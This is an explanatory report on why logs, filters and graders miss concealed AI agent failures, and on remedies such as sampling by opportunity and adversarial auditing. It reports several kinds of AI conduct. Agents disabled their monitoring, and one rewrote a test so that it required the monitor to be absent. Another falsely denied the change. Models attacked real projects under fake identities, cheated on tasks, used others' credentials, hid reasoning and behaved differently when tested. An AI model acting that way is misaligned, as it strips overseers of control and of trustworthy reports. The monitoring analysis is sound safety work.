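An agent can affect what the developer sees of its own episode and of later ones. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work had weakened the company's monitoring. One dates from 3 October, and OpenAI discovered the other on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

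Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both. The first is the earlier Slack case, in which a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from staff feedback and told it not to post any messages. When the misalignment monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and told the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

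In the second case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a reference program without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra passed the job to a subagent with a looser instruction, and both agents took that instruction as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning these changes, and when the user asked directly, it denied removing the monitor.

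The first agent left a record that a later search could find. The second agent's run was also under observation, but the program it altered would have run without a monitor. OpenAI has seen agents in several other cases launch a new workload with monitoring turned off. A filter can't flag traffic it doesn't receive, so one agent's actions can reduce the inclusion probability of many later episodes to zero.

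OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, and its systems did not automatically stop either run. OpenAI has since updated the automatic reviewer for its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety case for monitoring each category of workload, and to shut down any workload that does not meet this requirement.

Evidence from outside an agent's own messages can reveal what those messages leave out. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 of those runs. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project under false identities, then edited its earlier messages after someone called out the activity.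 AISI's security team discovered the incident by noticing unusual data transfers.

### How much the models write down

Filters and graders rely heavily on what a model writes while it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

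Models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which has helped monitors. AISI measured how far this is still true by having models answer mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can reason more without writing can also leave more of its reasoning out of the log, though these times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a harmful action.

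Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more than 13,000 tasks and instructed it to alter its reasoning in some way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. AISI found that models still struggle to leave out specified content when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

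In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of monitorability in its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study linked a decline in monitorability to growing capability, model design, training methods and the wish to save computing power, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. In AISI's simulations, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. In some of OpenAI's tests, however, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. Both groups measured what models can do when asked to, and AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in real use.

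The cost of computing can make records less informative even when no model is trying to hide anything. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and the small model is easier to monitor. But in OpenAI's tests the small model needed more computing power, so a company that handles millions of requests has a reason to choose the larger model, whose records are less informative.

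### Whether the grader recognises the failure

A grader may see the whole record of an episode and still label the episode harmless. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier model to review another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

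In one of AISI's security simulations, by contrast, the grader missed more violations when it saw the full reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The grader may have accepted plausible justifications for actions it would otherwise have questioned. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

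The reasoning made less difference for ordinary chat. In the comparison described earlier, hiding it from the grader raised the average forecasting error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance. This comparison can't measure how many concealed failures the graders missed, because failures they can't recognise even with the reasoning are missing from both the forecast and the production rate.

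Williams and colleagues acknowledge that graders often can't detect deception unless a model's reasoning reveals its intent. They think the reasoning generally still does, but that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats the monitoring of reasoning as a chain of five conditions, much like the four gates here. Because a single problem can show up at several points in the chain, its framework identifies the earliest condition that fails. The same rule is useful for the gates. If an agent never wrote down why it took some action, replacing the grader will help less than keeping a better record of the action.

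### Whether the failure happens again

In the same July evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each new attempt had the same chance, a single replay would usually not include such an action. But when Anthropic replayed the most serious run from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

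AISI replayed the incident from a standard summary of what the agent had done so far. It rewrote the summary several times to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this didn't reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When asked separately, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, but its reasoning during the task often concluded, wrongly, that the target was simulated. A grader that relied on this reasoning would have classed a deliberate attack on a stranger as a mistake about the environment.

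Newer models behaved better in these replays, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. If the models behaved better because they recognized the evaluation, a lower score may not mean a safer model.

If a failure recurs in 20% of replays, replaying the episode ten times gives an 89% chance of producing it at least once, which raises the share of concealed failures that survive all four gates from 0.45% to about 2%. But the grader still has to recognise the failure in the new model's run. If the grader never recognises that kind of failure, it will pass every replay, however many are run.

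### Concealment and conduct that leaves little trace

A log may contain little about a model's conduct for different reasons. The model may have intentionally concealed it, withholding or distorting information so that someone wouldn't find out. Or it may have had no need to write about the conduct or didn't think it was worth mentioning. For example, an agent that leaves a security flaw in a program without reporting it may have planted the flaw, or may have made a mistake and had nothing to report.

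The most direct evidence of intentional concealment is text in which a model plans it. For example, the summaries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training included instructions to hide mistakes. IT-Online reports that some told the model to invent missing historical data without disclosing it, or to hide mismatches between versions of a source. Earlier evidence comes from tests that gave models a reason to deceive. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a project with the research group Apollo Research, counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests and o4-mini in 8.7%. Special training cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.3%, although OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might explain part of the improvement.

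Astra falsely denied removing the monitor, but it's less clear that the agent meant to deceive. OpenAI suggests that the two October cases may be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. There is also some evidence against successful concealment. 凤凰网 reports that Astra agents had tried to alter records of their own runs, but that their reasoning in those cases remained transparent and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Souly and colleagues gave four models opportunities to sabotage safety research and confirmed no instances of sabotage. Both findings are reassuring, but only about failures that the investigators could recognise.

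Conduct that leaves little trace has been documented in more models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined models that broke the rules of cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the exercise. Every model AISI checked did this some of the time, and models often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules, because it controls how much it writes at each step. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and treats its counts as lower bounds.

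Models also leave influences out of their explanations when they have done nothing harmful. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, Exame reports. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

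The reason an episode leaves little trace matters when a developer estimates recall. If the agent leaves little trace whether or not anyone is watching, the developer can test its filter on similar examples and keep more detailed records of tool calls. If the model adapts to the monitoring, the measured recall may become wrong as soon as the monitoring changes. OpenAI plans to look for this adaptation with paired evaluations, repeated continuations from the same point and probes of the models' internal activity. A pair might be two tasks that differ only in whether the agent can remove a misalignment monitor or an unrelated tool. If agents removed both equally often, carelessness would be a better explanation than a wish to avoid oversight.

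### When selection depends on the hidden conduct

An ordinary filter miss often has a cause that the developer can see. If the filter does badly on translated text, for example, the developer can sample more translations and weight the results. This works when, among episodes whose records look alike, the chance of selection is unrelated to what the model did:

P(selected | record, conduct) = P(selected | record)

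Concealment breaks this condition because the conduct the developer wants to count also determines what the record contains and whether anyone selects it. Two migration jobs may look identical in the stored text even though one agent kept a safeguard and the other quietly removed it, so no weight based on the text can distinguish them. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

Concealment can distort comparisons between models as well as totals. Suppose an old and a new model each commit 100 harmful acts, of which 80 are visible in the old model's records and 40 in the new model's. A filter that catches three-quarters of the visible acts and none of the hidden ones will flag 60 for the old model and 30 for the new one. Harm will appear to have halved, even though both models committed the same number of harmful acts.

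OpenAI's replays of internal coding tasks produced 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents the difference as a sign of better alignment, but Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more of its misconduct. If the two models behaved equally badly, the monitor's recall for Astra would have to be 47% of its recall for Sol, for example 42% instead of 90%. That would be a very large drop, and OpenAI also reports improvements on other alignment tests, so at least part of the progress is probably real.

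AISI found the opposite for the same two models. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, Financial Express reports. The rate fell substantially when the researchers stated the limits more explicitly. Both results may be correct, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and hacking exercises are unlike most coding work. But the number of flags may depend on whether the model's reasoning looks suspicious, while a completed attack counts either way.

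Weighting also can't recover episodes with an inclusion probability of zero, and a larger sample doesn't help if the grader can't recognise the failures in it. If the grader misses all 200 inconspicuous failures in the invented log, a developer that has it read all 10 million episodes will have no sampling error but will still count 800 failures instead of 1,000, which is 20% too low.

The developer can then only set bounds on the number of failures. The minimum is the 800 confirmed failures, and without further evidence, the maximum is the number of episodes in the log. If only 50,000 episodes, including all 800 overt failures, gave the model enough access to do serious harm, the maximum falls to 50,000. If backups and network records also show that nothing harmful happened in 45,000 of those, the total is between 800 and 5,000. That range is still wide, but finding it doesn't require trusting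 the model's account of its own actions.

### Selecting by opportunity

The main remedy is to choose episodes by what the model could have done instead of what it appears to have done. The developer examines the situation as it was before the model acted and notes what the model had permission to change, which accounts and tools it could use, and how much damage it could cause. The developer then randomly samples situations with serious potential for harm, replays each one many times in isolation, and grades the outcomes.

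In the October migration case, a developer could select every job in which the agent had permission to edit code that controls monitoring, including those in which the old agent behaved well. After each replay, a program would check whether the monitor still worked and whether the tests still required it. The developer could then compare the agent's final report with the result. None of these checks depends on the agent having written down its reasons.

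A mined test set avoids two sources of bias if neither the old model's chance of failing in a situation nor the filter's chance of noticing the failure affects whether that situation is included. If the developer also knows how likely each situation was to be included, it can weight the results to estimate how often the new model fails per opportunity.

Suppose the 50,000 opportunities in the invented log include all 1,000 failures, so the old model failed in 2% of them. The developer samples 500 opportunities at random and replays each 20 times with that model. If replay is realistic, about 200 of the 10,000 runs will end in failure, including about 40 of the inconspicuous kind. Multiplying the 2% rate by 50,000 gives the correct total of 1,000. The standard error of this estimate ranges from about 70 if every opportunity carries the same risk to about 310 if each one either always or never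 leads to failure.

AISI says that establishing whether models will misbehave when they get the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what they can do. One difficulty is that the developer may not recognise when a model has that chance. Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents began with about 141,000 records in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

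In its later search of 481 million records, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records (1.9%) to Claude for review. This wider search would be less likely to miss an opportunity for bad conduct, but the review still depended on Claude recognising the conduct, so Claude could have missed a well-concealed incident that the first stage had passed on. Replaying a sample of the 9.2 million records and checking the outcomes would have tested for such misses.

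Agents can also create opportunities they didn't start with, for instance by finding a password or escaping from an isolated environment. A list based on starting permissions will leave these out. If the developer adds situations in which the old agent found a password, the selection again depends partly on what that agent did. Starting the replays before the agent begins exploring avoids this problem, but fewer runs will reach the dangerous point.

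Replaying the same situations many times is a poor way to rule out rare failures, because the replays may not be independent. Suppose 10,000 replays from 500 situations all end safely. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to 0.03% per opportunity, or 15 failures in the whole log. But if a model always fails in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the rest, a sample of 500 situations has a 61% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, however often the developer replays them. The safe limit is then about 3/500, or 300 failures in the log. A developer that worries about failures with a specific trigger should therefore use its computing power to test more situations, with fewer replays of each.

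A model may also recognise the replay as a test. Suppose it would fail in 2% of real opportunities but recognises 80% of replays and always behaves well in those. The measured rate will be 0.4%, and the developer will estimate 200 failures instead of 1,000. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, 凤凰网 reports, although this doesn't mean that it changed its behaviour. If a model recognises a test without writing that down, the developer can't identify those runs and exclude them to correct the rate. Selection by opportunity therefore works much better for failures that leave little trace than for a model that deliberately behaves well under observation.

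Outcome checks also miss some episodes. A program can quickly detect that a monitor is missing or a payment was unauthorised, but bad advice may take months to cause harm. When another model simulates the agent's tools, the check is only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulator wrongly reports that a command failed, a damaging action will look harmless.

### Adversarial auditing

A developer can also search for concealed failures without using deployment logs. OpenAI gives auditor agents considerable computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor sets up a task, observes what the model does, then changes the task or its surroundings and tries again. It can explore situations that are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, or where a real failure would do too much damage.

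OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked them. In other cases, models tried to get outside their isolated environment to recover lost data, or made up replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's existing tests, the company validates the finding and builds a fixed evaluation from it, and the resulting test set does not depend on what a filter previously flagged.

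This method can't measure how often a failure happens in deployment, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong. The model may also recognise that the setting is artificial. The auditor has to recognise misconduct when it occurs, but this is easier than recognising it in a log, because the auditor controls the environment and can record every file and account before the model starts.

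Audits can also improve the search of a log. The developer can take the failures that an auditor provoked, remove the model's reasoning from them, and test how many its filter catches. It can also search real traffic for opportunities for similar failures. If an audit shows that a model removes validation checks when they slow it down, the developer can select every logged job in which the model could have edited such a check, and replay those jobs even if nothing in the record looks wrong.
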